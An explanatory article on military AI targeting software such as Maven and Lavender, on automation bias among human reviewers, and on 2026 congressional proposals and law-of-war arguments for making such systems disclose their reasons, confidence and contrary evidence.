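# Requiring military targeting software to show its reasons, its confidence and the evidence against a target

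## Target recommendations and the people who review them

Some armed forces use software to help them find people and objects to attack. The software searches large amounts of surveillance data for possible targets and sends each one as a target recommendation to a reviewer, who may be an operator, analyst or commander. The reviewer accepts or rejects it. Such software is a military decision-support system, meaning that it analyses data and advises a person, who makes the decision. It differs from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has switched them on.

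Lawmakers, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a number of scholars have proposed that targeting systems show the reviewer more than the recommendation. A disclosure requirement would make a system show why it flagged the target, how confident it is, or what evidence there is against the flag. Supporters fear that reviewers now approve recommendations they have no means of judging. Sceptics point to experiments in which explanations led people to accept more of a system's advice without catching more of its mistakes. Both arguments depend on what reviewers currently see and do. Little is publicly known about this, and much of it comes from a few officials and a small number of officers who talked to journalists.

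### From data to strike

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, divide targeting into steps such as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target, and note that software can assist with each. Computers have done some of this work for decades. Older programs follow rules written by a programmer. For example, a program can calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel load and speed, and it will give the same answer every time. Newer programs rely on machine learning. Developers give a model many examples, such as thousands of pictures in which people have marked the tanks, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. The developers don't write the rule for recognising a tank and can't simply read it from the trained model.

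The fullest public description of how data leads to a strike is of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, whose lead contractor is the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the narrow public aim of identifying objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the book *Project Maven* (March 2026), said on GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026) that when the programme began, analysts were looking at perhaps 4 percent of the footage.

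A target recommendation starts with data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown considerably since.

The next step, fusion, puts the feeds on a single map, so that an analyst looking at a crossroads finds its radar return, intercepted call and drone image in one place. The feeds arrive in incompatible formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its first years, has estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it.

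A model then searches the data. In Maven this has mostly meant computer vision, in which a program scans video or satellite pictures, recognises classes of object and draws a yellow box on the user's screen around each one it finds. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that in an early trial in Somalia the algorithm judged every video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off and the analysts soon stopped using it. The developers also had to choose between a box and a solid blob, which could hide whether the person underneath had a weapon on his shoulder. Other systems search records about people. They compare what an army knows about each person, such as phone use and contacts, with what it knows about confirmed members of an armed group, and mark anyone who resembles those members.

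Software can rank the resulting list. Ian Bremmer, who interviewed Manson for GZERO World, cited reports that the Pentagon used AI to generate hundreds of strike options in Iran, rank them by priority and assess their legality. In the part of Maven that the Pentagon has demonstrated publicly, the software ranks ways to attack a target. A user selects a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel.

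In the same program, someone confirms or rejects the model's label, someone vets the target, a commander approves it, and a user orders the strike and watches the result. These may be different people, so a label that a junior analyst approves without much scrutiny can look like an established fact by the time it reaches the commander. A commander who examines only the last screen is unlikely to notice how weak the earlier check was. In at least one unit, people now take part at fewer points. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave Manson an unclassified demonstration of a decision cycle that used to involve people at six points. With Maven, software took over three of them, and a person only supervised at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

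### Wrong recommendations and opacity

A recommendation is wrong if it names a person or object that is not a lawful target, or not the one the attacker intended. The model may misread an image. When the United States used Maven to help Ukraine against the Russian invasion in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks in snow because their training pictures came from deserts. The model may also read an image correctly but rely on a file that is years out of date. A recommendation can be wrong even when the system works as designed. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that if a system's makers assume certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct them, Military Times reported.

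Reviewers have trouble spotting such errors partly because of opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system arrived at its output. Some of this opacity comes from the model. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same commission that small changes in input can produce very different outputs in statistical systems, and that even later investigators may struggle to reconstruct how the more complex ones reached a recommendation. But much of it occurs because the relevant facts are in the database and the screen does not display them. A disclosure requirement can address that by changing what the screen shows. When the model itself is the obstacle, a separate technique has to produce an explanation, which may not be true.

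### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have admitted using AI in the campaign, mostly in general terms. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools". His command did not name Maven to Manson, who told Hendrix that she had established its use through separate reporting.

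The most specific official statement comes from a lawsuit over air pollution, in which the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sought to shut down gas turbines that power data centres for Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi to dismiss the case on national security grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reported. In support, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, swore a statement about Maven and the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that runs inside it, in which he referred to "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

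News accounts disagree about which program Stanley credited with the strikes. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that Stanley said Maven "enabled" them and separately praised the Grok model for its efficiency. Common Dreams reports that Stanley said the Grok model "enabled" them. The government has admitted the scale of the strikes under oath, but the contribution of any one program is a claim by a party with a reason to stress how badly it needs xAI's electricity.

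The rate works out at roughly one target every three minutes, day and night. It is weak evidence of how long reviewers looked at each target, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. Manson cautions that the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets may not be due to AI, although CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. The 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024 give a better idea of how much human attention is left for each target. In them, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff.

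Accounts also differ on whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Grok and Anthropic's Claude, pick targets at all. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that they speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets the way computer vision does. CNN's Lyngaas, citing several people familiar with the operations, reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. Both may be right. A former technology chief of Maven told Manson that a language model can absorb thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time, which a commander could fairly describe as flagging potential targets.

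Manson's book describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it and began approving its recommendations in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus (2026) quotes the passage in a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), summarising Manson's account, adds that he could see little of why the machine had flagged the targets. He was almost certainly describing work from before the strikes on Iran, since the book appeared within weeks of the first ones, although commentators have linked the story to Iran. The story is one officer's recollection of his own habits, so it is credible evidence of how he worked but cannot show how common the habit is.

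Officials deny that the machine decides. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, according to Lyngaas. Some people have also told Manson that Maven makes targeting more accountable than before, because every piece of data carries a tag that investigators can follow. If so, the tags would help a headquarters or an inquiry after the event, but they would help a targeter only if the software showed him the tagged data while he was deciding. CSIS, which worked from public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, describes the yellow box, the strike options and tools for checking the labels. It does not describe a display of reasons or confidence next to a detection, though the working software may well have one.

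### Lavender in Gaza

The other much-cited case involves people as targets. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an Israeli military system called Lavender. The investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), and +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). Most later descriptions of Lavender, in both newspapers and policy papers, rely on those six officers' accounts.

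+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* describes a system designed to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. Officers told the magazine that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to make sure that the person was male.

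That check shows how a review can take place and still do almost nothing. It will stop a strike if Lavender has marked a woman, but not if the system has marked the wrong man, however carefully the officer performs it.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people cleared for attack, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may ignore a rule requiring independent examination. But they contradict each other on whether the army enforced that rule, because the officers said the army itself had released them from it. No outside body has published an inspection of the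 system or its records, so what Lavender's users saw and did is known only from these conflicting accounts.

### Automation bias

Many readers see in both stories what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. When the machine is wrong, this bias results in overreliance, meaning that the person accepts bad advice. Just Security cites Lavender as an example and adds that operators who rarely judge for themselves can lose the skill to do so.

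The Lavender account fits the term less well than it seems to. An officer who has orders to adopt a list and 20 seconds for each name may know that the machine makes mistakes, but he lacks the time and permission to disagree with it. Mysyshyn said at the September hearing that the person who makes the final decision often does not have enough information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. A disclosure requirement supplies information, which would help the artillery targeter somewhat if he kept clicking because he did not know the reasons. It would do very little for an officer whose superiors had already approved the list.

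Rapid acceptance does not prove automation bias either. If nearly all the recommendations that reached the targeter were right, a careful reviewer would also have accepted nearly all of them. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, would settle the matter, but measuring it requires someone to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked at the same hearing how far the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation of the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Any role for AI in that strike is unproven.

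### A van with something on its roof

An invented case shows what the three disclosures would add. A drone films a road outside a town. A detection model draws a box around a white van, labels it a missile carrier and recommends it to a reviewer as a target. On the most basic version of the screen, she sees only the van, the box, the label and two buttons.

The system could also give her its reason, which is that the model responded to a long cylindrical object on the van's roof. It could give her a confidence score for its output, in this case 0.87. And it could give her contrary evidence: another camera filmed the same van unloading pipes at a building site the previous afternoon.

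The stated reason lets the reviewer zoom in on the roof and check whether the cylinder is a missile, provided that the model really did respond to the roof. The score looks like an 87 percent chance that the van carries missiles, but it may not be one. Only the pipes give her grounds to reject the target, and the system can show them only if it has searched the other camera's footage and matched the van. A reviewer who saw the reason and the score but not the pipes would probably feel surer about the strike than one who saw only the box, even if the cylinder was a drainpipe and the recommendation was wrong.

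## What the proposed requirements say

Most of the detailed wording comes from the United States Congress, where senators introduced several bills on military AI in June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, and Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending and armed services panels, also introduced a bill on 8 June, and it has advanced further than the others. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee copied most of it into its draft of the annual defence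 authorisation act, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has also made a proposal.

The authorisation act sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. Congress passes one nearly every year, so a provision in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a stand-alone bill.

The proposals differ in what a system would have to show, who would see it, when they would see it and what exceptions apply. Timing matters because a stored record, like Maven's data tags, can help an investigator after a strike without ever appearing on the reviewer's screen. Engineers need different information, such as what data the model was trained on and the conditions in which it fails, but this is of limited use for judging whether a particular van is a target.

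The main Senate provisions compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it would make available | To whom | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act, Section 3(d) | Technologies and data sources that staff can audit and explain | Relevant personnel with clearance | No time stated | "To the greatest extent possible"; weapon systems only |
| HALO Act, Section 3(e)(3) | Feedback on the quality and sufficiency of input data | Operators | Real time or near-real time | Weapon systems only |
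| HALO Act, Section 3(b)(2)(C) | Records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | People checking compliance | After an engagement | Weapon systems only |
| Gillibrand's bill, Section 4(c)(3) | Information needed to understand the basis for significant outputs | The accountable decision-maker or chain of decision-makers | No time stated | "To the extent technically feasible" |
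| Kelly's bill, Section 3(b)(4) | Information on system status and decision logic | Operators | No time stated | "To the maximum extent practicable" |

### What the HALO Act would show

Of the bills by Gillibrand, Kelly and Schiff, only Schiff's HALO Act has a provision with "explainability" in its heading. That provision, section 3(d), would require the department to build covered systems from technology and data that cleared staff can see and audit, and which must be "explainable to the greatest extent possible by relevant personnel". Under this wording, staff would have to be able to explain the technology and its data sources. An engineer could probably do that by describing how the developers trained the model and which satellites supply its data. The subsection would not require anyone to tell the reviewer why the model picked out a particular target.

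Gillibrand's bill has a similar clause requiring the technologies and data sources to be "explainable to" relevant personnel, but it covers only the weapons that the bill exempts from a general ban on autonomous weapon systems. The clause also has its own qualifier, "to the maximum extent practicable consistent with military necessity".

Qualifiers like these could remove most of the duty. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that it is almost impossible to understand how such a system reaches a decision. If he is right, "the greatest extent possible" may require very little explanation. The phrase could also be read as obliging the department to use the best explanation technique available, however good that is. Under either reading, the explanation would not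 have to be faithful, that is, to report what actually drove the output.

Section 3(e)(3) would require a system to give operators feedback on its status, including "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon", in real time or close to it. This is the only disclosure in the three bills with a deadline tied to the operator's work. It would help with some of the errors that targeting software makes, because a reviewer could learn that the video was poor, that a feed had dropped out, or that the file on a building was years old.

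Data quality differs from confidence, though. A model can mistake a drainpipe for a missile in a sharp picture, or attach a high score to a blurred one. The word "sufficiency" could be read more broadly. One camera may be too little evidence for calling a van a missile carrier, and a strict reading of the bill could require the system to tell the reviewer that it had used only one. That would be close to disclosing a check that the system never made. But the provision treats data quality as part of "system status", so the department could reasonably read it as covering only whether the sensors and feeds are working.

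The record-keeping duty covers the reasons for a particular target most clearly. Section 3(b)(2)(C) would require each system to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after the engagement. This duty is not qualified by "greatest extent possible", so an investigator would have a firmer claim to the system's logic than the person deciding on the strike. Another clause would require commanders and operators to analyse the system's output, and would require interfaces and training to make them do so, but it doesn't list what information they should be shown.

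Section 6(b) of the bill touches on the problem of the 20-second review. It provides that testing "may include" how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject or challenge recommendations. A tester who did this properly would learn far more about a system than the explainability clause would reveal, but the word "may" lets the department decide whether to do it.

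### Whether the HALO Act covers targeting software

Section 3 of the HALO Act applies to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system that uses AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets" or courses of action in support of decisions to use force. The verb "recommend" describes what decision-support software does, but the section covers only weapon systems, a term the bill never defines. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, likewise defines autonomous and semi-autonomous systems as kinds of weapon system, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Maven sends recommendations to a screen and does not fire weapons, so it may fall outside both the bill and the directive.

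A lawyer could still argue that the bill covers Maven. The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, cue them to human operators and prioritise them. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is wider than the Pentagon's, because it includes one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone, where the directive's wording is "select and engage". On this reading, Maven, the drone and the missile together make up one weapon system, and Maven performs the listed functions within it. The argument is respectable, but the definitions only set out which weapon systems count as semi-autonomous. They don't turn a separate program into a weapon just because it does some of the same work.

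Section 10 makes it less likely that Section 3 covers targeting software. Under Section 10(d)(5), the design duties of Section 3 do not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Read literally, this exception excludes a stand-alone targeting program. But it also lifts Section 7, which among other things forbids the department to use AI to infer a person's religion or race. Schiff can hardly have meant to free all non-weapon systems from those bans, so he may have had only supply vehicles and similar machines in mind. Even on that narrower reading, targeting software would have to qualify as a weapon system under Section 3.

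Section 10(e) excludes a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets "without further intervention by or communication with a human operator". This probably covers software that finds targets on its own, even if people read the results afterwards. One could argue that a target recommendation is itself a communication with an operator, so software that sends recommendations falls outside the exception. But the exception would then cover only systems that never report what they find, which would be of little use to an army. Under the broader reading, a program that only produced a list of suspected militants, as the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described Lavender, would fit the exception. Maven would fit it less well because it also ranks ways to attack.

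So the department would have a good argument that the explainability and data-quality duties don't cover software that only recommends targets. Schiff's bill uses a broader term in Section 7, but not in Section 3. Section 7 applies to any "covered artificial intelligence capability", defined as any AI that the department designs, buys, deploys or uses, which would plainly include Maven.

Even if a court or a future secretary treated targeting software as a semi-autonomous weapon system, some of the act's requirements would not apply. Section 4 exempts semi-autonomous weapons that cannot operate autonomously from the high-level review that other systems must pass before development and again before fielding. Testing under Section 6 would still be required, because Section 10 doesn't waive it. Within 180 days of the act taking effect, the Secretary of Defense would have to attest to Congress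 whether each covered system in use complied, and "immediately cease all use" of any whose compliance he could not attest to. That gives the Pentagon a strong reason to read the act's scope narrowly.

### Access to the basis of a recommendation

Gillibrand's bill would cover targeting software whether or not it is a weapon. Section 3 lists the kinds of AI that the secretary must designate as high-consequence, and one of them is AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations". The department could not approve such an application for operational use until an under secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior had determined in writing that it met minimum requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, documentation of known limitations and failure modes, and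 logs for later investigation.

Section 4 would apply to every high-consequence application that the department approves for operational deployment, including target recommendations, cyber operations and nuclear planning. The secretary would have to name an accountable human decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each application. Those people must have access to the information they need to understand the basis for significant outputs or recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". They must also have the authority and practical ability to override the system or switch it off.

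This is the clearest duty in any of the Senate bills to give someone the reasons for a target recommendation, but it leaves several points unclear. The accountable decision-maker may be the commander who approves the strike, while the analyst who first confirmed the label may have no right to the reasons. "Access" could mean a panel on the screen or a request to another office. The duty covers only "significant" outputs, and a headquarters that handles hundreds of recommendations a day might decide that few of them qualify. No clause expressly covers software already in use, such as Maven, whereas the HALO Act has a timetable for reviewing it.

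Section 4(c)(5) requires only that decision-makers have "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents for further human review". It has attracted attention because it seems to send uncertain outputs to a second person, but an army could comply with a written instruction telling analysts to call a supervisor when they have doubts. The system would not have to calculate or display its uncertainty, and the bill sets no level of uncertainty at which a recommendation must go to someone else. If the software shows only a yellow box, the procedure depends on the analyst becoming suspicious without help. A second reviewer is still a safeguard when somebody already doubts a recommendation.

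### Decision logic for operators

Kelly's bill applies to any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates, which on its face includes Maven. So far as practicable, systems would have to give operators enough information about their status and "decision logic" to understand, oversee and control them. In effect, they would have to show operators their reasons. However, the clause refers to *weapon system* status, and the bill's aim of "ultimate human responsibility" is also defined in relation to weapon systems. The department could cite this wording to exclude decision-support software, although it would have less to rely on than under the HALO Act.

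"Decision logic" could mean general rules, such as comparing vehicles with pictures of launchers, or it could mean what the model responded to in one case. Only an explanation of the particular case would lead the reviewer to check the van's roof. Kelly wants operators to understand the system well enough to control its behaviour, and knowing the general rules might be enough for that.

Two other provisions in the bill could affect whether reviewers can disagree with the software. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, which would preserve a skill that automation tends to erode. They could also formally report problems with the software's interface, such as showing too little information to judge a target, without fear of reprisal.

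The Senate committee took up much of this but appears to have weakened the part about reasons. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the committee's text requires systems to provide "adequate monitoring data to controllers" and to keep records of target selection data and logic. It thus requires logic in the records but only monitoring data for controllers. Monitoring data could include reasons, but the phrase fits a supervisor watching an autonomous weapon better than an analyst judging a recommendation. The Coons-Reed bill similarly directs the secretary to ensure that personnel "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The committee's text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was trying to encourage their spread while setting limits on them.

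### The House provision and the state of the legislation

The proposal that most plainly covers targeting software is section 1513 of a draft the House Armed Services Committee released in May 2026. It would direct the Pentagon to revise its policies, including Directive 3000.09. According to the committee's summary in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the revised policies would cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted wording that includes operational planning, target development, engagement recommendation and weaponeering (choosing munitions for a target). The directive dates from 2012 and was last updated in 2023. It has focused on weapons and their operators, and Clark called the extension to planning a "big change".

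The House draft is much vaguer about what the new policy should contain. The policy would have to set "risk-informed requirements" for approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability and operational use. Auditability is the closest of these to a disclosure requirement, but audits usually happen after a strike. As summarized, the provision would let the Pentagon write a policy on logs and approvals that doesn't change what reviewers see on screen, or one that requires the software to show reasons and calibrated confidence scores.

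By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the proposed requirements. The House passed its version of the authorisation act by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a vote on 14 July to limit debate on taking up the committee's bill failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. The two armed services committees then began negotiating a single text, which could keep, weaken or drop the rules on military AI. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the committees' leaders were still working on it at the end of November. Senator Tim Kaine had told reporters earlier that month that he expected the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". In December the trade paper's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still described the prospects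 of a different provision, on a proposed command for autonomous warfare, as tenuous.

The stand-alone bills have less time, because any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should improve the prospects for proposals from Gillibrand, Kelly and Schiff, although the president could still veto them. The previous year's authorisation act already contains AI provisions. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI highlights a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models, procurement rules and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Judging by their titles, these provisions cover how the department buys and governs AI, not what a reviewer sees.

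Directive 3000.09 is also due to be revised under a June 2026 order. Because the secretary can rewrite a directive without Congress, a directive is the quickest way to introduce a disclosure requirement, but the requirement would also be easy to drop later.

### Principles, recommendations and the government's position

Traceability is one of the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. It requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operational methods, and that data sources and design procedures be transparent and auditable. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of responsible use called explainability and traceability, under which AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". NATO connects this with review, verification and validation. Both principles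 describe the qualities of a system and the people who look after it. Neither entitles a reviewer to see why the system flagged a particular target, even if the reviewer counts as relevant personnel, and "appropriate" is too vague for an inspector to measure.

Schiff's HALO Act would require the AI in covered weapon systems to be consistent with the 2020 principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so a later rewrite by the department would not lower the standard. It would also direct the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". This would leave the hardest drafting to the office that promotes AI within the department.

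In its 2019 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for human control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. It identified poor explainability, unpredictability and bias as obstacles. These concerns support giving reviewers more information, but they fall well short of specifying what the software should display. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Arthur Holland Michel argues that the understanding people need varies with their role, the system and the circumstances of its use. An engineer's explanation may therefore be useless to an analyst, and if a rule requires "explainability" without saying for whom, designers will not know which kind of explanation to build.

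The American government has largely answered such proposals by saying that the law already applies and people already make the decisions. Hegseth gave senators this kind of answer about the Iran campaign. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, American delegations have similarly argued that the existing law of war is adequate and have opposed a new treaty. The position has some logic, since a commander's legal duties are the same whether the target came from Maven or from an analyst with binoculars, and a rule about what screens must show may become outdated. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

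A rule that a human must decide leaves open what the human needs to know. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. There is a separate dispute over whether the law of war obliges an attacker to understand the reasons for a recommendation. If it does, a disclosure requirement would mostly help people carry out a duty they already have.

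### Error rates and contrary evidence

None of the three bills by Gillibrand, Kelly and Schiff would require a system to show a confidence score, or require such a score to match how often the system is right. They also would not make the Pentagon tell reviewers how many of a system's past recommendations proved wrong. They address errors through testing and reporting. The HALO Act would have the Pentagon send Congress after-action reports that assess the "effectiveness of human oversight", which could include how often reviewers catch errors, if somebody chose to measure it.

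Kelly's bill may produce better data by creating a central incident database modelled on aviation safety reporting. Units would have to report cases in which an AI system "selected or engaged" targets against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, whether or not a strike followed. If "selected" includes recommending, the database would hold both the wrong recommendations that reviewers stopped and those that got through and were discovered later. Analysts could then begin to estimate the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. The estimate would be too high, because unnoticed errors would go unreported, but the Pentagon has published nothing comparable. The Senate committee's text also includes an incident database. The Arms Control Association says the testing office on which the committee relies faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

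None of the three bills would require a system to look for evidence against a target, display it, or list the checks it had not made, and neither would the Pentagon's traceability principle or NATO's explainability principle. The closest provision is the HALO Act's reference to the sufficiency of data, which covers contrary evidence only on a generous reading.

Because of this omission, a system could satisfy all three bills in the white van case without telling the reviewer that there is footage of the van unloading pipes. Gillibrand's bill would give the accountable commander access to the basis for the recommendation, and Kelly's would give the operator the decision logic, but both would point to the cylinder on the roof. Under the HALO Act, if it applied, the system would report that the drone's video was clear and up to date. The footage of the unloading is on another camera and the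 model never used it, so it isn't part of the basis, the logic or the data inputs.

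## Whether the law of war requires operators to know the reasons

The law of war contains no rule about explanations. Some lawyers think it requires them all the same, because an attacker who doesn't know why a system flagged a target may be unable to carry out duties that the law does contain. Their argument starts from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In steps, it runs:

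1. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and if they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.
2. Nobody can verify a claim without access to the grounds for it.
3. A bare target recommendation, such as a box and a label, gives the reviewer no grounds.
4. So the system must show the reviewer its grounds.

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, comes close to this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He writes that it is difficult for a commander to verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. He notes that domestic law similarly requires police officers to state the evidence that justifies an arrest. But the four steps hold only if verification without the grounds is impossible, which is a stronger claim than Sullivan's.

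### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could put a civilian under attack. With targeting software, those stages include deciding which class of people is a lawful target, choosing the features the system will use to recognise its members, running the system, and locating the person it names.

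Mistakes at the later stages can be as deadly as a wrong legal judgement. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about potential targets, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify them properly.

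The committee's words only partly support the case for disclosure. Somebody has to evaluate the intelligence, but the committee did not say that the officer who approves the strike must do it personally. An army could argue that its engineers and intelligence staff evaluated the software thoroughly beforehand, and that the reviewer is only the last step in a process that verifies targets as a whole.

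The word "feasible" limits the duty further. Lawyers usually take it to mean practicable or practically possible, allowing for humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, extra staff or enemy targets that escape. He imagines a measure that would halve a system's wrong recommendations. If 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, the measure removes 10 of them. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, it removes 1 from every 200, and the army has a much stronger justification for leaving it out.

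Whether this test requires an explanation depends on the system. Showing a reviewer the date of a file that the software already holds takes almost no effort, so it is hard to call infeasible. Explaining why a neural network labelled a van a missile carrier takes more work, and the explanation may not accurately describe how the network reached that label. An explanation also has to reduce errors to count as a precaution. If explanations lead reviewers to accept more recommendations without rejecting more of the wrong ones, as some experiments have found, Article 57 gives no reason to require them.

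In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) reach a firmer conclusion about weapons. They find that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a fully opaque system could violate it, because commanders could neither foresee nor explain what the system does. Their analysis mainly concerns machines that act physically and excludes purely digital systems that support tactical decisions, so it applies to a program like Maven only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a person reviews the program's output before a strike, although she may not be much of a safeguard if she cannot judge what she is approving. According to the Asser Institute (2024), the two scholars have since proposed a guideline, derived from existing law, for trading explainability against performance.

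### The rule of doubt

Under Article 50, a person whose status is uncertain "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood treats Article 50 as a reason to set targeting systems conservatively, so that they flag fewer civilians even if they miss some real targets.

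It is unclear how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply. Every recommendation could be wrong, so if any possibility of error counted, nobody could ever attack on the basis of one. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and does not override his duty to protect his troops.

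The rule also does little for a reviewer who has no particular reason to doubt. If she sees a yellow box around a van and the words "missile carrier", she may feel quite certain, though she would start to doubt if she saw the pipes. Article 50 governs what she does once she has doubts, but the obligation to look for facts that might raise them comes from the duty to verify.

### States outside the Protocol

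The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty itself therefore does not apply to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran or to Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, the two cases that have done most to prompt the debate.

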